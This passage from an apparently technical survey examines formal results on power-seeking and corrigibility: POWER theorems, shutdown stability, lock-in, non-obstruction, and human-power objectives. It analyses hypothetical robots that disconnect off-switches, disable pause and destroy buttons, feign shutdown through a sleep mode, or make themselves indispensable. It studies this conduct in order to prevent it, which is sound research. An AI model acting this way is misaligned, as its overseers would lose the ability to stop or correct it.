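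The original three-state model gives a weaker result. Disconnected is a single permanent state in that model, and a robot that leaves the switch alone ends up in Off because the human eventually presses it. A robot that maximises long-run average reward therefore disconnects the switch for only half of the reward draws. The strong incentive calculated for that model came from a particular reward, which gave reward for work and none in Off. *Most* rewards favour disconnecting only if the model gives the robot more to do afterwards.

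### The symmetry argument

Turner and colleagues' theorems don't depend on uniform random rewards. They rest on a counting argument, which runs as follows in the example with three jobs and long-run average reward:

1. Take any rewards that make accepting shutdown the best choice, such as 0.9 for Off, 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.2 for C.
2. Swap the rewards of Off and A. Job A now pays 0.9, so disconnecting is best. Swapping Off with B, or Off with C, has the same effect.
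3. These swaps give three different reward functions, because the 0.9 ends up on a different job each time. Two different starting points can't lead to the same result by the same swap either, since undoing the swap recovers the starting point.
4. Each reward function that favours shutdown therefore has three partners of its own that favour disconnecting. Of the 24 ways to arrange the four numbers, 6 favour shutdown and 18 favour disconnecting.
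5. The particular numbers didn't matter, so the ratio is the same for any four different rewards.

A reward function's orbit is the set of all its rearrangements. Turner and colleagues say that "most" reward functions favour an action when, in every orbit, at least as many rearrangements favour it as favour the alternative.

In larger environments, "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" compares the sets of options available from different states. Each policy has a visit distribution, which records how often it visits each state, with later visits discounted. One state has at least as many options as another if swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns the second state's set of visit distributions into a subset of the first's. The first state then has at least as much POWER for most reward distributions. If two actions lead to separate regions that the agent can't otherwise enter,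 the action that leads to the larger region is also optimal for most rewards.

This version works at every discount factor, but it needs a very exact match between the two regions. The match can be looser when the agent maximises long-run average reward, because then only the states or cycles it could settle in matter. Off is one such state, so if there are at least two others, most reward functions favour ending up elsewhere. In Pac-Man, for example, being caught by a ghost leads to one game-over screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible final states open. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghost, even though few resemble the game's usual score.

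Optimal policies do not always seek POWER, as a counterexample from Turner and colleagues shows. One action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, but the first action is optimal for only 1/3 of the reward draws. The first action is a detour that gives access to one extra final state, and for most rewards the agent can reach the best final state without it.

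### What the theorems assume

The result about shutdown relies on several assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and actions, and the agent can see which state it is in.
- The agent follows an optimal policy, so it acts as if it knew exactly where each action leads.
- Rewards depend only on the state.
- Every rearrangement of the rewards counts equally.
- The options that remain after avoiding shutdown include a copy of the options that shutdown leaves.
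- Off is a state that the agent can never leave, and the agent maximises long-run average reward.

The first version of POWER assumes that the agent knows where every action leads, which is a strong assumption. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy has the reader of their paper pick a winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say the reader has the power to win the lottery. They therefore define a second version that uses the best policy the agent *knows*. In their example there are five final states, and two of them each require one particular action out of 10^(10^10). With uniform rewards, an agent that knows nothing has a POWER of 1/2, one that can find three of the final states has 3/4, and one that can find all five has 5/6. An agent can thus gain power by learning, even if its environment stays the same.

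Counting every rearrangement of a reward function equally matters most when the results are used to make predictions, because developers don't choose rewards at random. TurnTrout's bounds on corrigible rewards have the same limitation. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward power-seeking.

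### Agents that are not optimal

Most trained agents fall well short of optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition called retargetability, which applies to any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and produces a decision. The procedure is n-retargetable from outcomes A to outcomes B if every setting that makes it favour A has n different permitted rearrangements that make it favour B. Among all the permitted rearrangements of any setting (its orbit), at least n times as many then favour B as favour A.

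The decision procedure need not be sensible. Suppose Pac-Man's decision depends on a number from 1 to 6, and he walks into the ghost only if the number is 1. He survives under five of the six settings, even though nothing in this procedure resembles a goal. A more realistic example is an agent that tries five opening moves in a video game, learns the reward for each, and then repeats the move that looked best. With enough trials, the reward functions that make it more likely to learn one of the other four moves than "down" outnumber those that make "down" more likely by at least four to one.

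A procedure that always chooses A isn't retargetable, however, and neither is one too weak to find B. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the second case with *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game known to be hard for learning algorithms. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to leave the first room, so changing the rewards for items elsewhere can't make it collect them. Go-Explore, a later method designed for exploration, probably could be redirected this way. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, and so more likely to produce agents that seek power.

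A training method is useful because developers can retarget it, for example from cleaning to cooking, but for corrigibility, a change of task shouldn't turn an agent that accepts shutdown into one that refuses it. With respect to shutdown, the method should resemble the procedure that always chooses A. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem doesn't rule out such a method, since it applies only where retargetability holds, but it also doesn't show how to build one.

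### Goals learned in training

Another gap is that a trained agent may not have the training reward as its goal. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, apply the counting argument to the goals an agent might have learned instead. They call a goal training-compatible if the agent's behaviour in training would be optimal for it. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin is always at the far end of the training levels. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end" are therefore both training-compatible, and an agent with the second goal ignores the coin when someone moves it.

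Training doesn't constrain the rewards that a goal assigns to states the agent never visited. Krakovna and Kramar imagine a new situation in which the agent can shut down or carry on, and none of the states it can reach appeared in training. If a goal favours shutdown, they swap the reward of the shutdown state with that of some state the agent could visit repeatedly. In their model the agent receives the shutdown state's reward only once, so the swapped goal favours carrying on if the discount factor is high enough. The swap doesn't change the rewards of the training states, so the new goal is still training-compatible. If n states can be swapped with the shutdown state in this way, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that strictly favour one option favour avoiding shutdown.

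To turn this fraction into a probability, they assume that the agent learns a goal, that training picks it uniformly at random from the compatible set, that rewards are non-negative, and that there are finitely many states and actions. The uniform choice seems the least plausible assumption, because learning algorithms favour some patterns over others even when the data fit both. The proof also depends on shutdown itself being new to the agent. If developers train an agent on shutdown requests in many settings, the reward of the shutdown state can no longer be swapped freely, so the proof doesn't apply. The agent might still refuse to shut down in an unfamiliar setting, but this argument no longer gives a reason to expect it.

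### Options that cannot be ranked

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, drops the assumption that agents collect rewards step by step. His agents face a finite tree of choices and chance events that ends in outcomes, and they maximise expected utility. His only assumptions about their goals are that no outcome is more likely than another to be the favourite, that no assignment of utilities is ruled out in advance, and that an agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes.

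An agent's position in the tree gives it a set of lotteries, the probability distributions over outcomes that it could bring about. Tarsney proves that if one position offers every lottery that another does and at least one more, a random agent is more likely to choose the position with more lotteries. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller in every direction, the agent chooses that position with probability 1. Survival fits this pattern with a little idealisation, because an agent that stays on can usually produce the same outcome as being off by doing nothing. Money and computing power may also fit it, if they help with almost any goal.

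But most real choices give up some options to gain others, and Tarsney has a negative result about such choices. Suppose there are four outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others.

| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome to 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
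| Likes three outcomes (1 each) and dislikes one (0) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Likes one outcome (1) and dislikes three (0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection against the bad outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the good one. So which position a random agent is more likely to choose depends on how common each kind of agent is. Tarsney concludes that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict agents' choices when we know so little about their goals. POWER gives every state a number only because someone has first chosen a distribution of rewards. With independent uniform utilities, the two positions above have the same average value, 0.6.

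Tarsney makes an exception for agents with a realistic chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most such agents will find this power attractive unless they have to give up a lot to get it or their prospects are already good. He expects the general argument to predict much less in a world where even the strongest agents remain fairly limited.

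### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering people

Many people cite these theorems as evidence that AI could permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that they don't support this conclusion. The conclusion requires that a wide range of agents would seek power *to a catastrophic degree*, and an agent's other goals may give it reason not to, just as they may give it reason not to resist shutdown.

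He raises three objections. One is that avoiding shutdown isn't the same as disempowering anyone, and an agent might preserve its options to save the whales. This is correct, and Turner and colleagues largely agree in the original paper. They only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, and they write that they don't yet formally understand when POWER-seeking disempowers other agents. In his thesis, Turner goes further and predicts that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. That prediction needs premises that the theorems don't supply. The objection matters little for corrigibility, though, because a system that avoids shutdown is incorrigible whatever its other goals.

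Thorstad also argues that designers could easily defeat the counting argument by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, that the agent can never leave. In the example with three jobs, a Dreamland with four states in which the robot could settle would contain the best state for 4/7 of the draws, and a Dreamland with 97 such states would contain it for 97%. Most rewards would then favour entering Dreamland. One could reply that a sensible agent would see all those states as much the same, but then it isn't clear why we should have counted states at all.

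This objection seems right about using the theorems as predictions. The count depends on how finely the modeller divides up the world, and a finer division of Off can reverse it. The objection doesn't contradict the theorems, which apply equally well to a model that includes Dreamland. A defender could say that a model should distinguish only states that might differ in value under the agent's goal, but this requires knowing something about how the agent came to have its goal.

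The remaining objection, from Thorstad, is that rearranging an agent's rewards reveals little about the real agent. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers describes a possible person, but not someone he could easily have become, and adding blackmail and murder to his options doesn't make him more likely to do harm. Training may likewise make some goals far more likely than their rearrangements. Krakovna and Kramar's argument partly answers this by counting only goals that fit the training, but it assumes those goals are equally likely, which Thorstad's objection calls into question. *The Veto Variable* (2026) accepts the theorems within their assumptions and leaves open the empirical question of whether trained frontier systems represent shutdown as undesirable.

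### Whose options to keep open

An instruction to "keep options open" can lead a robot to protect people or to resist them, depending on whose options it keeps open. In the example with three jobs, a robot that keeps its own options open disconnects the switch, since this gives it a POWER of 3/4 instead of 1/2, while a robot that keeps the human's options open leaves the switch connected.

Penalising the robot's POWER would make disconnecting less attractive, but it would also discourage useful improvements, as AUP's penalty on gains does. The penalty wouldn't stop the robot from taking actions that leave both sides with fewer options, such as wrecking the control room and itself.

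The robot's power also need not come at people's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza who would all go along with anyone's suggestion. Each can bring about any choice of toppings, so each has absolute power over the order. People compete for power when they want different things and won't defer. So a robot that defers to its operators can make them more powerful as it becomes more capable. A specification of corrigibility should therefore concern what the human can bring about, including through the robot, and treat the robot's own POWER mainly as a warning about what it may have an incentive to do.

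### Not seeking power as a property of the tree

Turner and colleagues define power-seeking by comparing actions. An action seeks more POWER than another if the states it leads to have at least as much POWER on average. A condition on the whole tree of possible futures would have to rule out such actions in every state the robot might reach, and the obvious ways to write one don't work well.

A designer could label each state "low" if its POWER is within a set limit, and then require AG low. But in the example with three jobs, when γ is close to 1, the robot's POWER is about 4/5 before it decides anything, because it can still reach the best of four permanent states. After it disconnects the switch, its POWER is 3/4. A limit between these numbers forbids the first state, where shutdown is still possible, and permits the second, where it isn't. EF off correctly permits the first state and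 forbids the second.

A rule against *gaining* POWER fails in the same way, because disconnecting reduces the robot's POWER from 4/5 to 3/4. In a deterministic environment, an agent with γ close to 1 can hardly gain POWER, because it can already reach everything it could reach later.

Comparing the available actions identifies the problem, since accepting shutdown leads to less POWER than disconnecting. But a robot that always had to take the action with the least POWER would turn itself off at the first opportunity, even if nobody had asked. If the rule applied only after a request, it would serve much the same purpose as the response rule AG(request → AF off). The designer could instead compare each action with doing nothing, but the choice of baseline then raises the same difficulties as in AUP.

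POWER has to be calculated on the environment's full tree, including moves that the robot could make but never does. If the calculation includes only the moves that the robot's policy makes, the robot has no choices left, and with uniform rewards its POWER is 1/2 in every state. Whether a policy seeks power therefore depends on both its choices and the environment's full tree.

### Whether acceptance of shutdown is stable

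A narrower condition is that the agent doesn't resist shutdown. Developers can test for this, but they also need to know whether the result will hold when the agent's surroundings change. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) proves that it does in two cases, if the change is small enough.

In one case, Gunter and colleagues consider agents that are nearly optimal for a known reward. They designate a set of safe states, such as Off, that the agent can't leave. They prove that if every policy within ε of optimal reaches a safe state in at most N steps on average, then in a sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of optimal reaches one in at most N + 1 steps on average. Two environments are similar if each state in one has a counterpart in the other with similar rewards and similar chances of moving to similar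 states.

The proof also requires that no unsafe state closely resemble a safe one. Without this condition, an agent may "play dead". Suppose a robot has a sleep mode that is identical to Off, except that the robot can choose to wake up with a tiny probability at each step. Gunter and colleagues show that adding such a state can be an arbitrarily small change to the environment, yet under the best policies the robot may then go to sleep and never reach Off. A robot that passed every test with a real off state could therefore fail once such a sleep mode became available.

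The other case concerns a fixed policy, such as a language model whose weights don't change. The states include the model's internal representations of its inputs, so similar inputs correspond to nearby states. Gunter and colleagues prove that a small change in the inputs or the environment can't cause a sudden drop in the probability that the model eventually shuts down. They bound the rate of decrease by

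(1/(1 − λ)) × (1 + 1/(1 − λ)) × the number of safe states,

where λ is a number below 1 that is larger for systems that take longer to shut down. With one safe state, the bound is 110 if λ = 0.9 and 10,100 if λ = 0.99. If a change of size 0.001 is small enough for the theorem to apply, it lowers the probability of shutdown by less than 0.11 when λ = 0.9, but the bound is useless when λ = 0.99. The guarantee is therefore much stronger for systems that shut down quickly.

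Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of safety is weak, since an agent can resist shutdown for a while and still count as safe if it stops later. Adding a small chance of shutdown to every step makes any environment safe by this standard. A random hardware fault exposes the same weakness in AG EF off. They also warn that the permitted changes may be too small to matter in practice, and that this problem grows as models improve. A more capable model is better at telling a test from real use, so its internal representations of the two are further apart and the bound on its behaviour in real use is weaker.

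## Human options and lock-in

Besides the option to shut a robot down, people may want to keep the options to give it a new goal, replace it with another system, or go back to doing its job themselves. A designer can state these demands as a set of goals, each of which is a set of states, such as the states in which the robot is off.

Lock-in for a goal g is entry into a region of the tree from which human choice can no longer bring g about. A state belongs to this region if g is false there and, in every state the system can still reach, either g is already true or the human has no strategy that leads to g whatever the robot does. With ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", the condition is

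¬g ∧ AG(g ∨ ¬⟨⟨human⟩⟩F g)

In the robot-and-switch model, Disconnected is locked in for "off" even if the robot can turn itself off there, because the human doesn't control that choice. A robot that takes over the controls for an hour and then returns them locks nothing in. If it could return them but never does, the human is locked out on the tree of futures possible under the robot's policy, but not on the environment's full tree.

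### When a working off-switch is not enough

Suppose a robot runs a town's electricity network. At first the town employs the people who ran the network before, so it can turn the robot off without losing power. Some years later those people have left, and turning the robot off causes a blackout that nobody knows how to end.

The robot never touches the switch and stops promptly after every button press, so it satisfies all the shutdown formulas discussed so far. But the town is now locked in with respect to the goal "robot off and power on", because the operators can no longer achieve both together. Adding "power on" to the list of protected goals doesn't help, since the operators can still reach each goal separately, so the designers have to protect the combination.

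The operators may also stop using the button. Suppose the town gets 10 a year from running the network itself and 12 when the robot first takes over. Once the staff have gone, the robot's service declines until it is worth only 4, but shutting it down would cause a blackout worth −20, so operators who weigh this up correctly will leave it on. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, point out that an agent that obeys every shutdown request can still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. To prevent this, they add a condition called caution, which requires the expected utility of shutting the agent down to be at least 0, where 0 is a neutral outcome. The robot in the town fails this test. But expected utility is an average, so an agent can pass even if shutdown would be disastrous in a few states. A condition on the tree should therefore apply the test in every state the system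 can reach.

Carey and Everitt also use an electricity network as an example of a system that may be dangerous to switch off directly. They write that shutdown would ideally include responsibly returning control to the user. If the designers include this handover in the definition of "off", the original shutdown formula protects both shutdown and the handover.

Shutdown can also come too late. A robot might cut down an old forest in an afternoon, before anyone notices. The operators could have stopped it at any moment, but stopping it afterwards doesn't bring the forest back. Requiring the robot to stop within a set time of being told to doesn't limit how much it does before anyone sees a reason to stop it.

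### Non-obstruction

In 2020 Alex Turner proposed that the benefits of corrigibility come from a more general property, which he called non-obstruction. Switching the AI on should not reduce what the human could achieve, whichever goal in some chosen set 𝒢 the human has:

V(on, g) ≥ V(off, g) for every g in 𝒢

Here a goal g assigns a payoff to each final outcome. V(on, g) is the average payoff if the human switches the AI on and then follows the plan they would follow for goal g, while the AI follows its own policy. V(off, g) is the average payoff if the human never switches the AI on.

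Turner illustrates this with a small game. The human first decides whether to switch the AI on. If they leave it off, they choose between donuts and dogs. If they switch it on, the AI chooses between pancakes, donuts and dogs. There are six ways to rank the three outcomes without ties. An AI that always chooses pancakes obstructs the four rankings in which something else comes first. An AI that always chooses donuts obstructs the three in which dogs rank above donuts, and one that always chooses dogs obstructs the other three.

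Any fixed choice therefore obstructs somebody. The AI can avoid this by asking the human which outcome they want and providing it. The human then gets the best of three outcomes instead of the best of two. The AI doesn't need to know the goal in advance, because the human's answer depends on the goal.

An AI that asks the human once and irreversibly carries out the answer also satisfies the inequality at the start of the game. This is fine for a human whose goal never changes, but someone who asks for dogs and later wants donuts is locked in. Turner notes that the inequality should hold throughout the part of the tree where the AI is on.

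Carey and Everitt formalized non-obstruction for shutdown problems. They call a human vigilant if the human requests shutdown whenever, given what the human knows, stopping is better in expectation than continuing. An AI is non-obstructive for all changes in the human's goals and behaviour that preserve vigilance if and only if it obeys shutdown requests and ensures that the human is vigilant. This result partly confirms Michael Dennis's conjecture that corrigibility may be the only way to be non-obstructive.

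However, their definition compares leaving the AI on with shutting it down after it has already acted. The robot in the electricity network example passes their test, because 4 is better than −20, but fails Turner's, because the town would have had 10 if it had never switched the robot on. A designer who wants non-obstruction to rule out indispensable machines should therefore use Turner's baseline.

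### Useful information that the inequality forbids

One published objection to Turner is that non-obstruction can prevent an AI from giving helpful advice. Suppose people want either P or Q but can't yet tell which. Their current plan would achieve 100 if they want Q and 40 if they want P. The AI knows of another plan that would achieve 99 for Q and, say, 95 for P. Most people would want to hear about it. But if they would then adopt it, telling them lowers what they achieve for Q from 100 to 99, so the inequality forbids the AI from telling them.

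Turner and his critic agreed that a small margin would handle the likely cases. For example, the AI might have to preserve at least 98% of what the human would otherwise have achieved for each goal. The advice above would then pass, but advice that reduced the result for one goal by 10% and doubled the result for another would still fail.

The reply also raises a problem with the baseline, V(off, g), which depends on what people would actually do without the AI, including their mistakes. They might rush to reshape the world around a narrow goal, such as a 1980s-hairstyle enthusiast's ideal society. The result would be excellent for that goal and poor for nearly every other. A non-obstructive AI has to match the excellent result, so it may have to make that society permanent, even if it can foresee that people will regret it.

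Turner answered that he meant non-obstruction as a way to understand why corrigibility is useful, not as a rule for an AI to follow. That is a fair defence of the concept, but anyone who wants a specification still has to decide whether an AI may accept a small loss on one goal for a large gain on another. The critic first suggested adding up the results over all goals, but later withdrew the idea because such an AI would look nothing like a corrigible one.

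### Human power in bits

Heitzig and Potham's objective sums over the goals people might have. Their AI models how people would behave if they had each possible goal, and it tries to keep many goals within their reach without trying to find out what they want. Heitzig and Potham derive the objective from a list of axioms in several steps.

1. **Capability.** For a human h and a goal g, which is again a set of states, C(s) is the probability that h reaches g from state s, discounted for delay. It is 1 if g is already true. Otherwise it is γ_h times the average C of the next state, or 0 if the process has ended.
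2. **Individual power.** The capabilities for all the goals are raised to a power ζ greater than 1 and added up. The base-2 logarithm of the sum is the person's power in bits: I_h(s) = log₂ Σ C(s)^ζ.
3. **Power of a population.** P(s) = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI_h(s)), where the sum runs over people. A larger ξ gives more protection to those with the least power.
4. **Power over time.** L(s) = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵣ^u × 2^(−ηP))^ρ], where the inner sum runs over the present and all future steps u, and E averages over possible futures.

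The AI then tends to choose actions that lead to a high L. Heitzig and Potham don't want it to maximise L fully, because the model may contain errors and L probably misses some aspects of power.

They argue that 2 is a natural value for ζ. With this choice, and counting only the goals mentioned, the second step gives these results:

| What the human can do | Sum of C² | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Reach one goal for certain | 1 | 0 bits |
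| Choose between two goals and reach either for certain | 2 | 1 bit |
| Choose between four goals and reach any of them for certain | 4 | 2 bits |
| Choose between four goals and reach any of them half the time | 1 | 0 bits |
| Choose between two goals with a switch that works 90% of the time | 1.62 | 0.70 bits |

Unlike ⟨⟨human⟩⟩F g, capability C depends on what people would actually do. If an operator has a strategy for stopping the robot but would never find it, the formula is true but C is 0.

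The third step strongly favours people who have little power. With ξ = 1, two people with 1 bit each have a combined P of 0. If one of them falls to 0 bits, P stays below 0 however much power the other gains. More generally, Heitzig and Potham prove that if k is at most 2^ξ − 1, no gain to k other people who start with 1 bit each can make up for one person losing their last bit. The fourth step similarly gives more weight to times when P is low. If η = 1, a step with P at −3 adds 8 to the inner sum before discounting, while a step with P at 3 adds only 1/8. The AI therefore avoids periods when people have very little power, even if they would have more later.

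### Pause and destroy buttons

Heitzig and Potham apply their objective to a robot that controls two buttons. One pauses the robot, and the human can use it again to restart the robot. The other destroys it. The robot can enable or disable both. Their model makes these assumptions:

- There is one human, who has y bits of power over other matters while the robot is active and only x bits while it is paused or destroyed.
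- Each enabled button gives the human one more bit.
- At each step, the human pauses the robot with probability p and destroys it with probability q, if the buttons allow this.
- The robot knows all these numbers and maximises L fully, with ρ = 1.

They conclude that for most values the robot disables the destroy button, and that it leaves the pause button enabled unless p, q or the value of the robot's help, y − x, is too large. In their simulation, with y = 100, x = 90 and γᵣ = 0.99, the robot leaves the pause button enabled if p is below about 1/11.

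However, the proof uses a different formula for power from the one in the paper's definitions. It scores y bits as −y^(−ξη), while the definitions imply −2^(−ξηy). With the second formula and ξη = 1, the robot leaves the pause button enabled when γᵣ × p × (2^(y − x) − 1) is less than 1. The same factors still matter, but the limit is much stricter when the robot is very useful.

| Value of the robot's help | The robot accepts a pause button if p is below |
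|---|---|
| 1 bit | any value |
| 2 bits | 34% |
| 5 bits | 3.3% |
| 10 bits | 0.1% |

The robot is even less willing to accept a destroy button, because the human would lose its help permanently. If its help is worth 1 bit and the human never pauses it, the robot accepts the button only if q is below about 0.17%. If its help is worth 10 bits, the limit is about 0.00025%.

Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether such refusals are undesirable, since the robot refuses only when refusing increases human power by their measure. For corrigibility, the refusals seem clearly undesirable. People most need to be able to stop the most capable robots, but this robot resists more as its help becomes more valuable. It also relies on its own estimate of that value, and if the estimate is too high, it will disable the buttons that people need to correct the mistake. Turning the robot off is permanent in the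 robot-and-switch model, so a robot with this objective would disconnect the switch if it thought itself useful enough.

A designer could avoid this by making shutdown a strict condition and using the measure only for other options. Heitzig and Potham mention a related design, in which the AI serves its current user but must not reduce long-run human power.

### Empowerment without goals

An older measure, "empowerment", does not depend on goals. Klyubin and colleagues defined it in 2005 as the channel capacity between a person's actions and the resulting states, which is the most information that a choice of action can carry about what happens next. Four buttons give 2 bits if each reliably produces a different result, and 0 bits if they all produce the same one. A switch that works 90% of the time and otherwise does the opposite gives 0.53 bits.

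Heitzig and Potham prove that their measure of individual power is at least as large as empowerment in a one-step choice, if ζ = 1, each outcome is a goal and the human is fully rational. The two measures can favour different behaviour when people make mistakes. A robot that maximises empowerment offers people as many options as possible, but too many options reduce individual power because people choose the wrong one more often. In one model of human error, a person who is twenty times as likely to pick the right option as any given wrong one should get about 19 options.

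Mistakes also give a robot a reason to ask for confirmation. Suppose a person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time and γ_h is 0.99. Their capability is 0.891 if the robot acts on the first command, 0.964 if it asks for confirmation once and 0.958 if it asks twice, so it should ask once. A robot that maximises empowerment has no reason to ask, because empowerment doesn't account for mistakes.

### Harms's measure of corrigibility

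Max Harms tried to measure corrigibility itself, starting with a definition of power that requires the human's *actions* to matter. In his example, Queen Alice values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite food 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. If her servants bring what she ordered 70% of the time and each of the other foods 15% of the time, her meals are worth 44.5 to her on average. If she ordered according to randomly chosen tastes instead, they would be worth 13.3 by her real tastes. Her power is the difference, about 31. If the servants always brought what she ordered, it would be about 57.

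If the servants instead read her face and bring pizza no matter what she orders, her meals are worth 80 but her power is 0. This seems right as a measure of control, because she could not correct the servants if they misread her. Under non-obstruction, they would still count as perfectly good servants.

Harms's measure of corrigibility multiplies how much an AI increases the human's power by how closely the human's values match what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. The second factor is meant to discourage manipulation. Harms acknowledged that it would also discourage the AI from discussing the history of philosophy, since this may change what people value.

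*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes building AI models whose only overriding goal is to empower a designated person, the principal, to guide and correct them. One of its suggested training methods rewards a model according to a formal metric of this kind. But Harms has since found that his formula rewards an AI for ruining the world.

The problem comes from subtracting the second term from the first. The first term covers a hypothetical person who has one set of values but takes an action that suits another set. The second covers a hypothetical person whose action matches their values. An AI that can observe both values and actions gets the highest score by obeying when they don't match and making everything as bad as possible when they do, which is usually the case in ordinary life. Harms now recommends discarding the formula except as a cautionary tale.

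### Which goals, and whose

All these proposals depend on which goals are in the set. A requirement to keep every goal within reach fails even in the robot-and-switch model, because Off is permanent. Once the human presses the button, they are locked in with respect to the goal "robot working", which they can no longer reach. If the designers protect both "robot working" and "robot off" against everyone's choices, including the human's, the human is never allowed to press the button. The designers can avoid this by exempting states that the human knowingly chose, but then they must define "knowingly".

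Measuring power in bits avoids an outright contradiction, but the designers must decide how finely to divide the goals. If people can paint a wall in any of 1,024 shades, they have 10 bits of power over its colour. The ability to stop the robot or let it continue gives them 1 bit. A robot that offers four times as many shades but removes the off-switch adds 2 bits and takes away 1, so it increases their measured power by 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham recognise that a set of goals can contain many versions of some goals and few of others. They suggest making every state of the world model a goal, but the result then depends on how finely the model divides up the world. The designers could give stopping the robot more weight than paint, but they would then have to decide how much more.

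A measure of human options also depends on whose options count. With ξ = 1, one person with 1 bit of power gives a total, P, of 1, and adding a second person with 1 bit lowers P to 0. Adding people lowers P unless they have unlimited power. This does no harm while the population is fixed, but it would matter if the AI could influence how many people there are. Heitzig and Potham expect problems with population ethics, and with deciding who counts as human, when the measure covers very large settings.

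### When an option is worth its cost

Some irreversible acts are good, such as eradicating smallpox, even though they close off a possible future. Heitzig and Potham show that a robot can increase people's power by giving up some of its own options. If it makes a binding commitment about how it will respond to commands, people can rely on that commitment when they plan.

Economists can compare the value of an option with the cost of keeping it. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied whether to develop a wilderness when nobody yet knows how much it will be worth. If people may learn more later, preserving the land now has extra value, called quasi-option value. According to the OECD, quasi-option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and the opportunity to learn.

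The same reasoning applies to the town. Suppose the robot proposes to dismantle the manual control room, which nobody could rebuild. Dismantling it saves 10 in the first year. Afterwards it saves another 100 if the robot proves reliable and costs 60 if it doesn't. The two outcomes are equally likely. Keeping the room permanently is worth 0.

| Plan | Average value |
|---|---|
| Dismantle the room now | 10 + 50 − 30 = 30 |
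| Wait a year, learn nothing, then dismantle it | 50 − 30 = 20 |
| Wait a year, learn whether the robot is reliable, and dismantle the room only if it is | 50 |

If the town expects to learn nothing, it should dismantle the room now. The chance to learn raises the value of waiting from 20 to 50, so the quasi-option value is 30. Waiting gives up the first year's saving of 10, which is less than 30, so the town should keep the room for now. If the first year's saving were more than 30, the town should dismantle the room now.

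Each condition matters. If the town could rebuild the room for free, its best plan would be to dismantle the room now and rebuild it if necessary, and that plan is worth 60. If a year's experience had only some chance of settling whether the robot is reliable, that chance would have to exceed 1/3 to justify waiting.

*Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) shows that quasi-option value differs from the value of information in the decision as a whole, although one bounds the other. In the example, learning raises the value of the town's best plan from 30 to 50, so the information is worth 20, while the quasi-option value is 30. Hanemann adds that some of his conclusions change when people can develop partially, as the town could by dismantling half the room.

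A rule against all lock-in would keep the control room however great the loss from keeping it, whereas this calculation shows how great that loss must be to justify dismantling the room. But the result depends on who supplies the probabilities. A robot that is 95% sure of its own reliability values dismantling the room now at 102 and waiting at 95, so it dismantles the room. If the robot is wrong about its reliability, the town has lost the means to manage without it. Potham and Harms would have the AI ask its principal for advice before irreversible or ambiguous decisions. When asking first isn't practical, they favour the action that people can undo. In one of their examples, an agent finds a refrigerator door open. It closes the door and tells the principal, who can reopen the door but couldn't restore spoiled food.

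In this calculation, waiting is worth 50 only if the town can act on what it learns. If the robot will dismantle the room next year whatever the evidence, waiting is worth 20. The value of keeping open any other option the robot could close likewise depends on whether people can find out what the robot is doing and stop or redirect it. It therefore seems reasonable to protect these abilities with strict conditions on the tree, and to weigh most other options case by case.

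### Losing options gradually

Lock-in can happen without any large decision. Suppose the town starts with 100 operators, loses 10% of them each year and doesn't replace them. It needs at least 40 to run the network and train successors. It has 43 after eight years and 39 after nine, so the ninth year's loss locks the town in, even though it is the smallest so far.

Comparing each year with the year before would therefore miss the danger. Turner compares the town with one that never switched the robot on, so his baseline includes the whole loss. He counts AI systems that slowly reduce people's control as obstructive, even if they are less capable than humans. Designers who allow a margin for small losses have to measure it from the same fixed baseline. If they allow a new 2% loss every year, within 35 years people may lose half of what they could achieve.

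Heitzig and Potham give this kind of decline as a reason for their work, citing a 2025 position paper by Kulveit and colleagues on existential risk from gradual disempowerment and a 2025 article by Ferdman on the loss of human skills to AI. Their objective may not prevent it. As people forget how to manage without the robot, x falls and the robot's help becomes worth more. With a pause probability of 1% per step and no change to its objective, the robot leaves the pause button enabled when its help is worth 2 bits but disables it when its help is worth 10 bits.

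One proposal is to make the robot assume that it may stop working at any step. It then has a reason to preserve what people can do without it, such as by keeping the control room staffed. This would also help keep x close to y, giving the robot less reason to disable the pause button.

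## Formal specifications of corrigibility

A robot that maximises human power may disable its own pause button, because it weighs keeping the button against everything else it could do for people. Most formal definitions of corrigibility try to prevent this trade-off, either by making the robot indifferent to whether the button is pressed or by ranking obedience above the task.

One change to the robot-and-switch model helps tell these proposals apart. So far, the robot has lost a step's reward by disconnecting the switch. Suppose instead that disconnecting can earn 1.5 in that step, perhaps because the switch draws power, while working still earns 1 and the discount factor stays at 0.9.

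### Utility indifference

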